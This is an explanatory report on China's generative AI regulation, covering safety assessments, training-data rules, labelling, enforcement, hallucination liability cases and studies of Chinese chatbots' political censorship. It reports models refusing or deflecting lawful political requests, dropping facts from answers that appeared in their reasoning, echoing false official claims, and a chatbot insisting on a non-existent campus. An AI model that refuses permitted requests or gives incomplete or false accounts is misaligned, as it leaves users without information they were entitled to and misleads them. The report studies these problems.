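Suppose the assessors put 1,000 sampled questions to a chatbot and find that 900 of the answers are acceptable. The chatbot has just passed. Because the questions are only a sample, its true rate of acceptable answers may be somewhat higher or lower than 90%. The usual formula for the margin of error at 95% confidence gives:

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.019

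The margin is about 1.9 percentage points, so the plausible range is roughly 88.1% to 91.9%. If the bank has only 2,000 questions, the sample is half of it, and the margin for the score on the whole bank falls to about 1.3 points. Either way, the sample is large enough for its purpose, though the test can still misjudge a borderline chatbot. Ignoring the bank's size, a chatbot with a true rate of 89% would have about a one in six chance of scoring 900 or more in a single test.

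The choice of questions is a bigger problem than sampling error. The calculation estimates how the chatbot performs on questions like those in the bank, which is not a random sample of what users ask. The bank's questions are meant to expose harmful output, so the chatbot may well do better in everyday conversation than in the assessment. But the provider also writes the questions. The national standard encourages it to keep a set of questions that provoke risky answers and use them to improve the model. The standard does not require these to differ from the assessment questions, so a high score may partly reflect practice on the same or similar questions.

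The score is also a poor measure of any single risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on false and harmful information, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A chatbot could answer all 25 unacceptably and still score 97.5% if its other answers were acceptable. Neither text sets a pass mark for each risk. The CAC's own testing may well be stricter, especially on political questions, but its criteria are not public.

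An answer can count as "acceptable" without being true. If a general chatbot gives the wrong month for a mayor's election, the answer is still acceptable because it contains none of the 31 risks. The chatbot could make a harmless factual error like this in each of its 1,000 answers and score 100%.

The assessment also covers accuracy elsewhere, but only through a review of documents. The main text requires technical measures to reduce errors, and assessors check for accuracy requirements in the provider's internal rules and for measures to improve accuracy in its technical plans. They don't have to ask the chatbot any factual questions. This matches the duty of effort in Article 4(5).

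A single accuracy mark would suit few services, and the right answer to many questions is open to dispute. But the standard could have required a factual test suited to each service and let the provider or its industry's regulator set the pass mark. The standard already requires thousands of questions on other subjects, so the work of adding a few hundred factual ones can't have been the main obstacle.

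### Limits on bad training data

Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the provider must check a random sample of its content. If more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. The provider must check again after collection, and may not train on data from the source if the result is above 5%. It must also filter the data from acceptable sources before training.

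For this purpose, illegal and unhealthy information means content with any of the first 29 risks. The two risks for sensitive services, including gross inaccuracy, do not count towards the 5%. A website would probably fail the check if one page in ten promoted a fake cancer cure, because that falsehood is harmful. A website that gets most battle dates wrong would pass, and a model trained on it might repeat the errors.

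The later checks also allow some bad data. A hand-read sample of 4,000 items can contain up to 160 unacceptable ones. Under the 2025 standard, assessors draw a separate sample for each medium, such as text or images. The software check allows 2%, which would be 20 million documents in a collection of a billion.

The standard is stricter about inaccuracy during annotation. If a spot check finds inaccurate content in a batch of examples that teach the model to perform tasks, the provider must annotate the batch again. This is the closest the standard comes to checking truth directly, but it applies to training examples, not to what the finished chatbot tells users.

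TC260-003 also barred providers from training on information that authorities had blocked under China's cybersecurity rules. The 2025 standard has no such clause, but this may make little practical difference because the filters for content that harms national security or the national image would remove much of the same material, including some that is accurate.

### Labels on AI-generated content

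Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label what their systems generate. The CAC's labelling measures require a visible mark, such as a watermark reading "content generated by AI", and a mark embedded in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside its content. The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 sets out the methods for both. Platforms and other software can read the embedded mark even if a viewer doesn't see it. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies in Shanghai have been testing whether they can recognise one another's embedded marks.

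A label shows where content came from, not whether it is true. The rules require a label on an accurate train timetable from a chatbot but not on a false rumour that someone typed by hand. Labels are most useful against content that misleads people because they mistake its origin. A viewer who knows that software made a video of a flood is less likely to mistake it for real footage.

Labels help much less with hallucinations. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents already knows that a machine wrote the answer, but may still believe an invented judgment. A label might remind the lawyer to check it, but because the same label appears on every answer, right or wrong, it doesn't show which ones to check.

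A missing label is easier for the regulator to prove than a harmful falsehood, because officials only need to know that the provider's system made the content. The CAC has also used labels in cases about falsehood. In February 2026 it acted against false information that people were spreading without AI labels, according to that month's AI bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

### What penalties can a provider face?

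The 2023 Measures contain few penalties of their own. Article 21 refers the authorities to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other laws and regulations. If none of these provides a penalty, the authorities can warn the provider, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the fault by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or if the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The April 2023 draft included a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but the final text dropped it, so any fine must be based on another law or regulation.

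The Cybersecurity Law is the most likely basis for a case about content. It requires network operators to stop the spread of prohibited information, and its penalties include fines, suspension of business, closure of a website and loss of licences. The latest amendments added an article on AI that, according to Mondaq's summary, supports the development of AI while stressing ethics, risk monitoring and assessment. These are mainly aims for the state, so the article alone is a weak basis for punishing a provider over a false answer, and the older duties on prohibited content are more useful.

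The legal basis for penalising harmless errors is even weaker. Under Article 21, officials could warn a provider that took no measures to improve accuracy, or order it to correct the fault. They would find it much harder to penalise a provider whose chatbot still made mistakes despite such measures.

Much enforcement happens without a formal penalty. Officials can summon a company to a meeting and demand changes, as the CAC's Shanghai office did in June 2025 with the makers of Zhumengdao, an app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar content. Mondaq found that the administrative penalties in known cases across China mostly concerned content safety management and failures to file.

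### Enforcement in 2026

In April 2026 the CAC announced action against three services: the video editor Jianying, the character-chat app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. It found that they had not effectively implemented the labelling rules, and cited the Cybersecurity Law and the 2023 Measures. Teleamazonas' *China sanciona a plataformas digitales por no etiquetar contenido generado con IA* (2026) reports that the CAC told local authorities to take measures including correction orders, warnings and "severe sanctions" against those responsible, but mentions no fine. Because the case was about missing labels, the CAC did not have to show that any of the content was false.

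On 30 April the CAC began a four-month national campaign against the misuse of AI. It targeted disinformation, violations of minors' rights, distorted versions of classic literature and what the CAC called "digital swill", meaning muddled or harmful low-grade content. According to People's Daily Online's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), officials also planned to check whether large models had completed their filings, how providers reviewed safety, and whether their training data was secure. The campaign therefore combined removing individual posts with checking providers.

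By September, authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items of unlawful or rule-breaking content, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to CAC figures reported in Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). These totals cover false information, violent and vulgar material, impersonation of real people, and content that harms minors. Xinhua gives no breakdown, so the totals don't show how much of the removed content was false or how much came from chatbots' own mistakes.

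The totals are also hard to compare with earlier ones. Merits & Tree's bulletin for July 2026 reports that the campaign's first phase removed more than 6 million items and dealt with over 14,000 AI products. A total for the whole campaign should not be lower than that, so the September figures may cover only a later phase or use different categories. Even consistent figures would measure activity rather than success, since removals could rise because officials were searching harder, people were posting more banned content, or both.

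Companies responded with tighter controls, according to the CAC. The providers of Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, four leading Chinese chatbots, strengthened their review of training data and output and did more to comply with the labelling rules. App stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo rechecked apps they already listed. Officials in Beijing had platforms upgrade their systems to detect new variants of banned material, and officials in Shanghai pressed platforms to audit themselves.

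The cases the CAC chose to publicise give a better idea of its priorities than the totals do. Xinhua mentions accounts that used face- and voice-swapping tools to impersonate public figures, and sites whose AI characters came with sexually explicit images, profiles or dialogue. None of these examples involves a provider whose chatbot simply got a fact wrong. The impersonators used AI to mislead people, and the AI characters' content was objectionable whether or not anyone believed it.

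## Who is liable when a chatbot states something false?

People harmed by a chatbot's false answer can sue the provider, even if the regulator takes no action. In the main cases so far, Chinese courts have held providers liable only if they were at fault, usually by taking too little care. A man who received false information about a university lost his case under this rule. A lawyer whom Baidu's search engine described as a convicted criminal won an apology but no money.

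### The campus that did not exist

In March 2025 a man signed up for a general-purpose chatbot, and on 29 June he asked it about applying to a university. The answer included false information about one of the university's campuses. He objected, but the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if this was wrong. After he pasted in admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot conceded the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, according to People's Court Daily's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026).

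The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG gives the date as January 2026, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, cites a post of 29 December 2025 in which the court said the judgment had already taken effect. The later date probably comes from newspapers, which reported the case in late January. HK01's *中國首例｜AI稱提供錯誤信息可賠10萬*, for example, relied on People's Daily and said the court had ruled "recently".

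### Why the user lost

The court first held that the offer of 100,000 yuan did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a promise of its own or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not set up the model to make such an offer, and nothing else it did suggested it was willing to be bound by the model's output. The court also thought people do not yet have good reason to rely on a promise that a chatbot generates at random. Some of these reasons would not help a shop that configures its chatbot to offer refunds, because the shop would be using the chatbot to state its own terms.

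The court then classified the chatbot as a service, as the 2023 Measures do, and applied the general liability rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code, which requires fault. Treating the chatbot as a product would have made the user's case much easier, because a manufacturer has to pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful.

It gave four reasons. First, a general chatbot has no specific purpose, and there is no practical quality test for its answers. Second, the answers are not usually highly dangerous in the Civil Code's sense. Third, providers cannot foresee or control the answers well enough. Fourth, liability without fault might burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry. The first reason would be weaker for a chatbot that only calculates drug doses, since it has one purpose and pharmacists could check its answers.

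The type of loss also mattered. The user said that he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the facts and pursuing the company. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, because it involves no injury to a person's body, property or reputation. The court held that such a loss does not in itself show that the company acted unlawfully, so it had to ask whether the company had breached a duty of care. It described three duties:

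| Subject | What the provider must do | How the court applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Review strictly for "toxic", harmful and illegal information | The answer was inaccurate rather than illegal |
| Warnings | State prominently that answers may be wrong, and warn again when a question touches on major interests such as safety | The company had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen |
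| Accuracy | Use techniques common in the industry to make answers more reliable | The company used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before answering |

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in People's Court Daily that a provider's duty on illegal content is a duty of result. The provider is at fault if its chatbot generates such content, whatever precautions it took. On accuracy, the provider owes only reasonable care, which matches the duty of effort in Article 4(5) of the Measures.

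According to CTILS, the court expects a chatbot to be about as reliable as the market average, and expects more of services for healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship. The standard for general chatbots is modest, because a provider whose chatbot invents facts about universities can still meet it if every other company's chatbot does the same. The court also counted the company's completed filing and security assessment in its favour, although that assessment barely tests a general chatbot's accuracy.

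The user would probably have lost even if the company had been careless. He offered no evidence that he had missed an application or paid extra costs, and the court found that the false information had not materially affected his decision. He had found the right information himself. More generally, users who heed the warnings and check a chatbot's answer will often have no loss to claim, and those who don't check may have to explain why they trusted the answer despite the warning.

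### The lawyer and the invented prison sentence

In September 2024, Li Xiaoliang, a Nanjing lawyer who regularly searched for his own name, found that Baidu's search suggestions linked it with a criminal conviction. Red Star News's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026) reports that he sent a letter to Baidu's legal department on 27 September and also complained by email and through a Beijing government hotline. Three days after the letter, Baidu's "AI Smart Answer", a generated reply that appears with the search results, stated that Li had received three years in prison for causing an explosion. It showed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe and linked to a criminal judgment against someone with the same name.

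The same feature could also get Li's history right. When he searched for how long he had been out of prison, it answered that the question was probably based on a misunderstanding and that he was still practising law.

Li sued. Baidu argued that nobody could have foreseen the hallucination, that the technology was at an early stage, and that Li's search had asked how many years he was sentenced to. Li replied that he had clicked on a phrase Baidu suggested. Baidu also invoked "technical neutrality", the idea that a company should not be liable merely for supplying a tool that can produce good or bad results.

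The trial court found that Baidu was not liable for the search suggestions, because they came mainly from what other people had searched for. But it held that Baidu was at fault for the AI answer and had harmed Li's reputation, because Baidu had used AI to combine the text and the photograph into a new statement that was false, damaging and clearly about him. On 12 March 2026 the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court dismissed Baidu's appeal. According to World Journal's *百度AI幻覺 捏造「南京律師被判刑3年」 本尊告贏了*, the appeal court accepted that the output was accidental, but held that Baidu's later corrective steps did not excuse it.

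The courts did not explain in detail how much care Baidu should have taken. Mengchun Zhang, a lawyer quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Decision in China* (2026), notes that the judgment leaves the standard of fault and the scope of a platform's duties unclear. According to MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026), the decision stops short of strict liability, which is liability without fault. In a case like this, however, strict liability and fault-based liability may be hard to tell apart. If a defamatory falsehood is enough to prove the provider's fault, even a careful provider has little defence.

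Xu Minchuan, a law scholar at Southeast University, argues for a stricter standard of fault in Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026). He says hallucination is a known risk of language models, so fault should depend on whether Baidu took the precautions it should have, not on whether it could foresee this particular error. He considers an accusation of crime high-risk content that Baidu could have screened. Other scholars in the same article propose that platforms check such claims against an authoritative database or several sources, with lighter checks for entertainment news.

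Li had asked for 1 million yuan and an apology on Baidu's home page. The courts ordered Baidu to apologize to him in writing but awarded no damages. World Journal reports that he had not proved his financial loss or emotional distress, while Legal Daily says the court also considered that the technology was immature and that Baidu had taken corrective steps.

A private letter does not inform a potential client who saw the false answer. Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, had proposed a better remedy, in which the provider sends a correction to the users who saw the false content or publishes one on a dedicated page. He thought damages should usually be low because the provider is merely negligent and the content often reaches few people. The assumption about reach is safer for a private chat than for a search engine, where anyone who looks up the lawyer's name may see a similar answer.

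Baidu missed the ten-day deadline for its apology, and apologised only after Li asked the court to enforce the judgment. By 22 September 2026 he had received the apology, but Baidu had also applied for a retrial. When a Red Star News reporter asked Baidu's chatbot about Li that day, it returned no relevant information, though it answered questions about other lawyers. If Baidu has blocked his name, as Li suspects, the block would prevent both true and false statements about him, and would also affect other people called Li Xiaoliang.

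### Why the two outcomes differ

The cases differ mainly in what the claimants had lost. Li's claim was about his reputation, which the law protects directly, and a false report of a prison sentence plainly damages a lawyer's reputation. The Hangzhou user had to prove an economic loss and could not. Li did not prove one either, and neither man received any money.

Warnings also worked differently in the two cases. The man who claimed harm from the false campus information had read it himself, so a notice telling him to check it could have protected him. Li already knew he had never been to prison. The risk to him was that other people would believe the chatbot's answer, and he could not make them heed a warning or check the answer.

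Baidu had also received a formal complaint before the false answer of 30 September, whereas the Hangzhou user had argued only with the chatbot. This makes Baidu look more careless, but the courts held it liable mainly because it had generated the content itself. A provider that had received no complaint might therefore still lose.

Cheng's distinction offers another explanation. If defamation counts as illegal content, generating it would itself establish fault, while for the wrong campus information the provider would owe only reasonable care. This fits both results, but it reconciles the cases after the fact. The accounts of the Nanjing judgment do not mention the three duties the Hangzhou court set out.

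### A tool for writing fake recommendations

In a case that became public in May 2026, the purpose of an AI writing tool counted against the two companies that ran it. The tool produced posts for Xiaohongshu, a social media platform known for users' personal recommendations. Mondaq's *AI“犯错”，谁之过？* (2026) explains that a user typed in keywords and received a first-person account of trying a product. The tool could also imitate existing posts. Some of its functions had Xiaohongshu in their names, and paid memberships cost 40 to 168 yuan, according to Jiang's *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (2026).

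Xiaohongshu's operator sued the companies that ran an AI tool, seeking 2 million yuan. Its copyright claim failed, but the trial court found unfair competition and awarded 200,000 yuan. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court also found against the companies but reduced the award to 100,000 yuan. EHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* reports that the companies breached their duty of care both in how they ran the tool and in the purpose it served.

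The appeal court considered whether the service used generative AI, was built for a particular setting, steered users towards a particular kind of content, and was run for profit. The companies argued that they merely supplied a neutral tool. Zhang Zongbin, an assistant judge, answered that neutral technology can still be used in ways that are not neutral. He added that providers should explain the limits of generated content, prohibit its use for false information and follow the rules of the platforms they write for.

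The court did not have to check whether any face cream or hotel in the posts was good, because a person who praises a cream she has never tried misleads her readers even if the cream is excellent. The decision comes closer to a conduct rule than the other two, since it concerned how the companies encouraged people to mislead others. But it protected the platform's commercial interest in authentic posts, so a shopper who bought the cream because of a fake post would need a separate claim.

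### How much care must a provider take?

Together, the cases suggest that a provider is liable for false output if it took less care than the content, the setting and its own role required. Warnings and standard techniques may be enough for an ordinary error by a general chatbot. The provider needs to take more care if the output accuses a named person of a crime, or if its tool makes money by inventing experiences.

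A copyright case supports the same graded approach. A platform let users train small add-on models on pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and other users could then generate similar images. The courts held the platform liable for contributing to infringement and awarded 30,000 of the 300,000 yuan claimed. Mondaq reports that the courts expected some care from the platform because it dealt directly with users and profited from the images, but did not require it to check everything in advance.

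Users who publish false AI content can also be liable. The Beijing Internet Court's *AI生成不是免责事由！* (2026) describes a man who posted a video about a dead livestreamer, using a script that a chatbot had written from online reports. He had checked neither the sources nor the claims, and had to apologise and compensate the streamer's agency. Yangcheng Evening News's *依法惩治“按键伤企”！* (2026) describes a similar ruling in Guangzhou. A blogger gave a chatbot a false 1,700-character document about an executive's alleged crimes and had it write a much longer article, which he published without checking. The article got about 11,000 views. The court rejected his defence that AI had written it.

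These judgments do not bind other courts, because China has no general system of binding precedent. Cheng says only that the Hangzhou ruling has great "reference value" for similar cases. In June 2026, the law institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences selected that ruling and the Ultraman case for a collection of notable AI judgments. But the Hangzhou Internet Court is a trial court, and the full text of its ruling was still not public in February 2026. *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information* (Zhu, 2026) still finds confusion over which standard of liability should apply to false personal information.

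Liability for serious physical or mental harm is also unsettled. CTILS asks what extra safeguards a provider would owe if a hallucination contributed to the death of a child or a mentally vulnerable user. The Hangzhou court's remarks on healthcare and companionship suggest a higher standard, but the court's decision did not rest on them.

### Should the user have to prove fault?

Xiao Wan, who heads a division of the Hangzhou court, defends the fault rule in People's Court Daily. A chatbot generates a new answer to each open-ended request, so its maker cannot inspect the answers in advance the way a factory inspects kettles. Xiao fears that strict liability at this early stage could have a "chilling effect" on innovation. *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li Shigong, 2026) includes a similar warning from Workers' Daily that frequent penalties for hallucinations could discourage experiments. Providers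 might also respond by refusing more questions, including many that their chatbots would have answered correctly.

However, the fault rule makes it hard for users to prove their case. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* summarises the Hangzhou ruling as requiring users to show that the developer was at fault and that the error caused actual harm. Users see only the chatbot's answer, while the provider holds the test results, complaint records and filter settings. The scholars in Legal Daily argue that the law should not simply ask the public to "tolerate errors". They want companies to disclose the data sources and logic of algorithms that affect people's personal rights, which would give claimants more evidence.

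Courts can also make it easier for users to prove their case. In Hangzhou, the company produced evidence of its own safeguards, so the user did not have to reconstruct how the model worked. In Nanjing, a judge asked Baidu why rival chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek had not produced similar results. An ordinary user can make that comparison, but a few correct answers from rivals don't prove much because any of these chatbots may answer differently the next time.

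A compromise would be to presume that the provider was at fault and let it prove otherwise. Article 1165 of the Civil Code allows this only where a law provides for it, so the legislature would probably have to pass one. A provider with good records of its tests and corrections could still win, and the user would not have to obtain those records first.

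## Do the content duties make chatbots more truthful?

No study appears to have isolated the effect of the 2023 Measures on how truthful Chinese chatbots are. Researchers have instead compared Chinese models with foreign ones, mostly on political questions. The Chinese models tend to refuse these questions more often and leave out more information, and they sometimes repeat false official claims. There is much less evidence on other topics, and it shows no clear difference.

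### False statements, refusals and omissions

A chatbot can fail to tell a user the truth by stating something false, refusing to answer, or leaving out important facts. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another chatbot might refuse to discuss him, and a third might correctly describe him as a literary critic but omit both the prize and the prison sentence.

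The rules give providers much more reason to avoid banned answers than to avoid refusals, because a banned answer can bring penalties, while refusals rarely cause trouble outside the tests before launch. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) connects this with "collateral censorship", in which a company that is liable for allowing too much, but not for blocking too much, tends to block more than it has to. Omissions are even safer for the provider, because users may not notice them.

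Suppose a chatbot receives 100 questions about recent protests. It gets 70 right and 20 wrong, and refuses 10. The provider then adds a strict filter, and the chatbot gets 50 right and 8 wrong, and refuses 42. Wrong answers fall by more than half, and the share of its answers that are right rises from 78% to 86%, but users get 20 fewer correct answers. Whether the chatbot has become more truthful depends on whether refusals count against it.

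### How often do Chinese models refuse?

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese. They drew the questions from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. Each model received each question in 100 separate conversations. The results are history by now, since seven of the models date from 2023 and the other two from 2025, but they usefully separate refusals from errors. For questions in Chinese, they were:

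| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 8% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 22% |
| Non-Chinese models | 0–3% | 6–10% |

An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts, so the last column includes evasive answers as well as fabricated ones. For example, when asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model said the government managed the internet in accordance with the law and did not mention the blocking system known as the Great Firewall.

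BaiChuan refused most of the questions, which may make it look more accurate in the table than it was. It appears as accurate as ChatGLM and about as accurate as the foreign models. But if the error rates are shares of all responses, about 21% of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely wrong, compared with 9% for ChatGLM.

Liu and colleagues tested newer models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, by asking for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They changed only the place names and the word for the government. In English, the four main Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

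The same models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. They don't seem to have confused criticism with organising. When the researchers asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four correctly recognised such criticism 95% of the time. (The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify some of the other requests.)

Counting refusals also misses part of the effect. When Liu and colleagues repeated the requests in Chinese, 23% of the political answers were deflections, such as heavily qualified advice or a referral to official channels, compared with 2% in English. The coding of the Chinese answers is still preliminary, but a gap this large suggests that English tests that count only refusals make Chinese models look more helpful to Chinese users than they are.

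### Omitted facts and official claims

Omissions are harder to measure, because researchers have to know what the model could have said. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made this easier by showing its reasoning before its answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each. R1 gave no answer on 12 topics. On another 72, about 11% of the total, its reasoning contained words from the topic but its answer contained none of them. The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model and compared the two models' answers. R1's tended to lack references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation.

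Counting words is a crude test, because an answer can describe a protest without repeating the question's words, or repeat them all and leave out the deaths. The comparison group is also small, with only 20 topics unrelated to China. R1 used at least one of the topic's words in every answer on those topics, but even if it had used none at the same 11% rate, there was about a one in ten chance that a sample of 20 would include no such failures. The answers on those 20 topics did generally keep more of the topic's words, which is better evidence that R1 treated the censored subjects differently.

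R1 also replaced answers with official language, even in the version people can download and run themselves. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected about 10,030 English prompts that triggered this behaviour or a refusal in R1, after removing prompts that other models flagged as unsafe. R1 refused outright in 3% of these cases, and in the other 97% it skipped its reasoning and gave a stock positive statement about China. For instance, it answered a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement by declaring that Taiwan had always been part of China. Because the researchers kept only prompts that triggered censorship, these percentages don't measure how common it is.

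The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured agreement with official claims more directly. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that three DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as four American models did. In one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 echoed such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. In a later test with more questions, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, 2025). The two evaluations used different question sets, so their scores are not comparable.

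CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, so it is not a neutral party. But the university studies broadly support its findings.

Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a test of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 2026 model, by the company CTGT. CTGT compared 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that did not mention it. DeepSeek refused the sensitive questions or gave answers that were too favourable to China. Albergotti reports that a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence that detention camps for Uyghurs existed.

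The ban on false and harmful information is unlikely to make providers correct a false statement like this one, because the CAC is very unlikely to punish a provider for repeating the government's position. A provider whose chatbot contradicted that position would run a bigger risk, since Article 4 also bans content that harms the nation's image.

### Errors outside politics

Chatbots that help programmers sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can then publish a malicious package under the made-up name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) gives rates of this error for five models, based on about 40,000 responses from each. Of the packages DeepSeek V3.2 mentioned, 4.80% did not exist. The rates for the American models ranged from 3.63% to 5.02%, and DeepSeek's rate did not differ significantly from those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini.

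The same test shows how refusals can make a model look more accurate than it is. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate per package mentioned, but the lowest share of responses containing an invented package, mainly because it refused almost a third of the prompts.

Chinese models also do well on difficult science questions. In NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 answered 91.4% of a set of graduate-level questions correctly, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. But the questions are multiple-choice, so a model that guesses some answers can still score well. The score is therefore weak evidence of how often the model invents things in conversation.

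These results give no sign that the content duties have made Chinese models unusually accurate or inaccurate on ordinary subjects. In an early assessment, *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, ChinaTalk likewise judged that the top Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship.

### Are the rules the cause?

Pan and Xu think that companies limit political answers to comply with government requirements, but they don't claim to have proved it. Their best evidence comes from 30 less sensitive questions in their set, on which the Chinese and foreign models differed much less. If Chinese models were simply worse, or their developers had different commercial aims, the gap should have been about as large on those questions.

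The study also compared models from before and after the Measures took effect. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before August 2023, refused far less often than the later ones. But this is only one model, and its academic origins may explain its openness. It was also already subject to China's older rules on online content. The difference between ChatGLM and later models could therefore reflect stricter enforcement of those rules, the new Measures or neither.

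Training data is the main rival explanation. China has removed some information from its internet for decades, so a model that learns from Chinese websites may never see it. The effect can also reach foreign models. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that examined Chinese media in CulturaX, an open collection of training data, and notes that the evidence does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of such bias in every model it tested.

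Missing data can't explain every omission, though, because R1 sometimes mentioned a subject in its reasoning and then left it out of the answer. Pan and Xu also found that refusal rates differed much less between Chinese and English in the same model than between Chinese and foreign models. Language mattered more in CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with official claims almost four times as often in Chinese. The Chinese training text could have caused that difference, or the developer may have taken more care over the language its domestic users speak.

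General caution may explain some refusals. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy, and Chinese law probably does not explain that difference. A model can also refuse because it lacks the information. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) makes this point about models that say they do not know a politician.

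Liu and colleagues also compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests. But when they divided the eight models into two groups of four in every possible way, about a quarter of the divisions produced a difference at least that large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference disappeared. The place-name experiment is stronger evidence that Chinese models treat China differently, but it can't show whether the 2023 Measures, older rules or the developers' own choices are responsible.

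### What would a better study compare?

A useful study would measure what a provider's filters do by putting the same questions to an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on a private server and through the provider's official service. The model's version, settings and access to web search would have to be the same in both places. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's official app adds filters that interrupt or overwrite sensitive answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sensitive prompts to Qwen3 Max returned errors, which suggests that a filter stopped them before they reached the model.

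This comparison would probably understate the effect of the rules, because a provider can also train restrictions into the model itself, as with R1, and a private copy would keep them. A difference between the two versions would also not show which rule the filters were meant to satisfy.

Comparing one service before and after its filing would give a better estimate of the Measures' effect. But a provider can't normally launch until the CAC accepts the filing, so outsiders rarely see the earlier version. They could sometimes test an in-house version, which the Measures exempt, or a model whose parameters the developer published before opening its service. They would also need to track similar services that filed at other times, since models improve over time for reasons unrelated to the law.

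A good set of test questions would cover sensitive politics, dangerous non-political falsehoods such as fake cancer cures, and harmless facts such as the dates of battles. Researchers would count correct answers, false statements, refusals and omissions separately. If the rules mainly serve political control, refusals and omissions should rise on the political questions, and answers to the other two kinds should change little. If the duty to improve accuracy works, false statements on the other two kinds should fall without a matching rise in refusals.

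### Political control or better sources?

The pattern of refusals fits political control better than a concern for truth. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models refused 54% of requests to help organise lawful activity in support of a government, compared with 24% of requests to express support for one. Helping to organise a rally doesn't spread false information, so a rule about accuracy wouldn't explain the refusals. A government's worry about collective action would, even when the rally supports that government. Qiu and colleagues found the most suppression on legal institutions, politics and history, and none on technology or the environment.

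The rules could still improve accuracy on other subjects. Article 4(5) requires providers to take measures to improve it, and the Hangzhou ruling gives them a reason to have their chatbots look up documents before answering. Refusing to answer can also be better than inventing an answer, for example when a user asks about a drug dose and the chatbot has no reliable source. Providers have commercial reasons to do these things anyway, so the law would account for at most part of any measured improvement.

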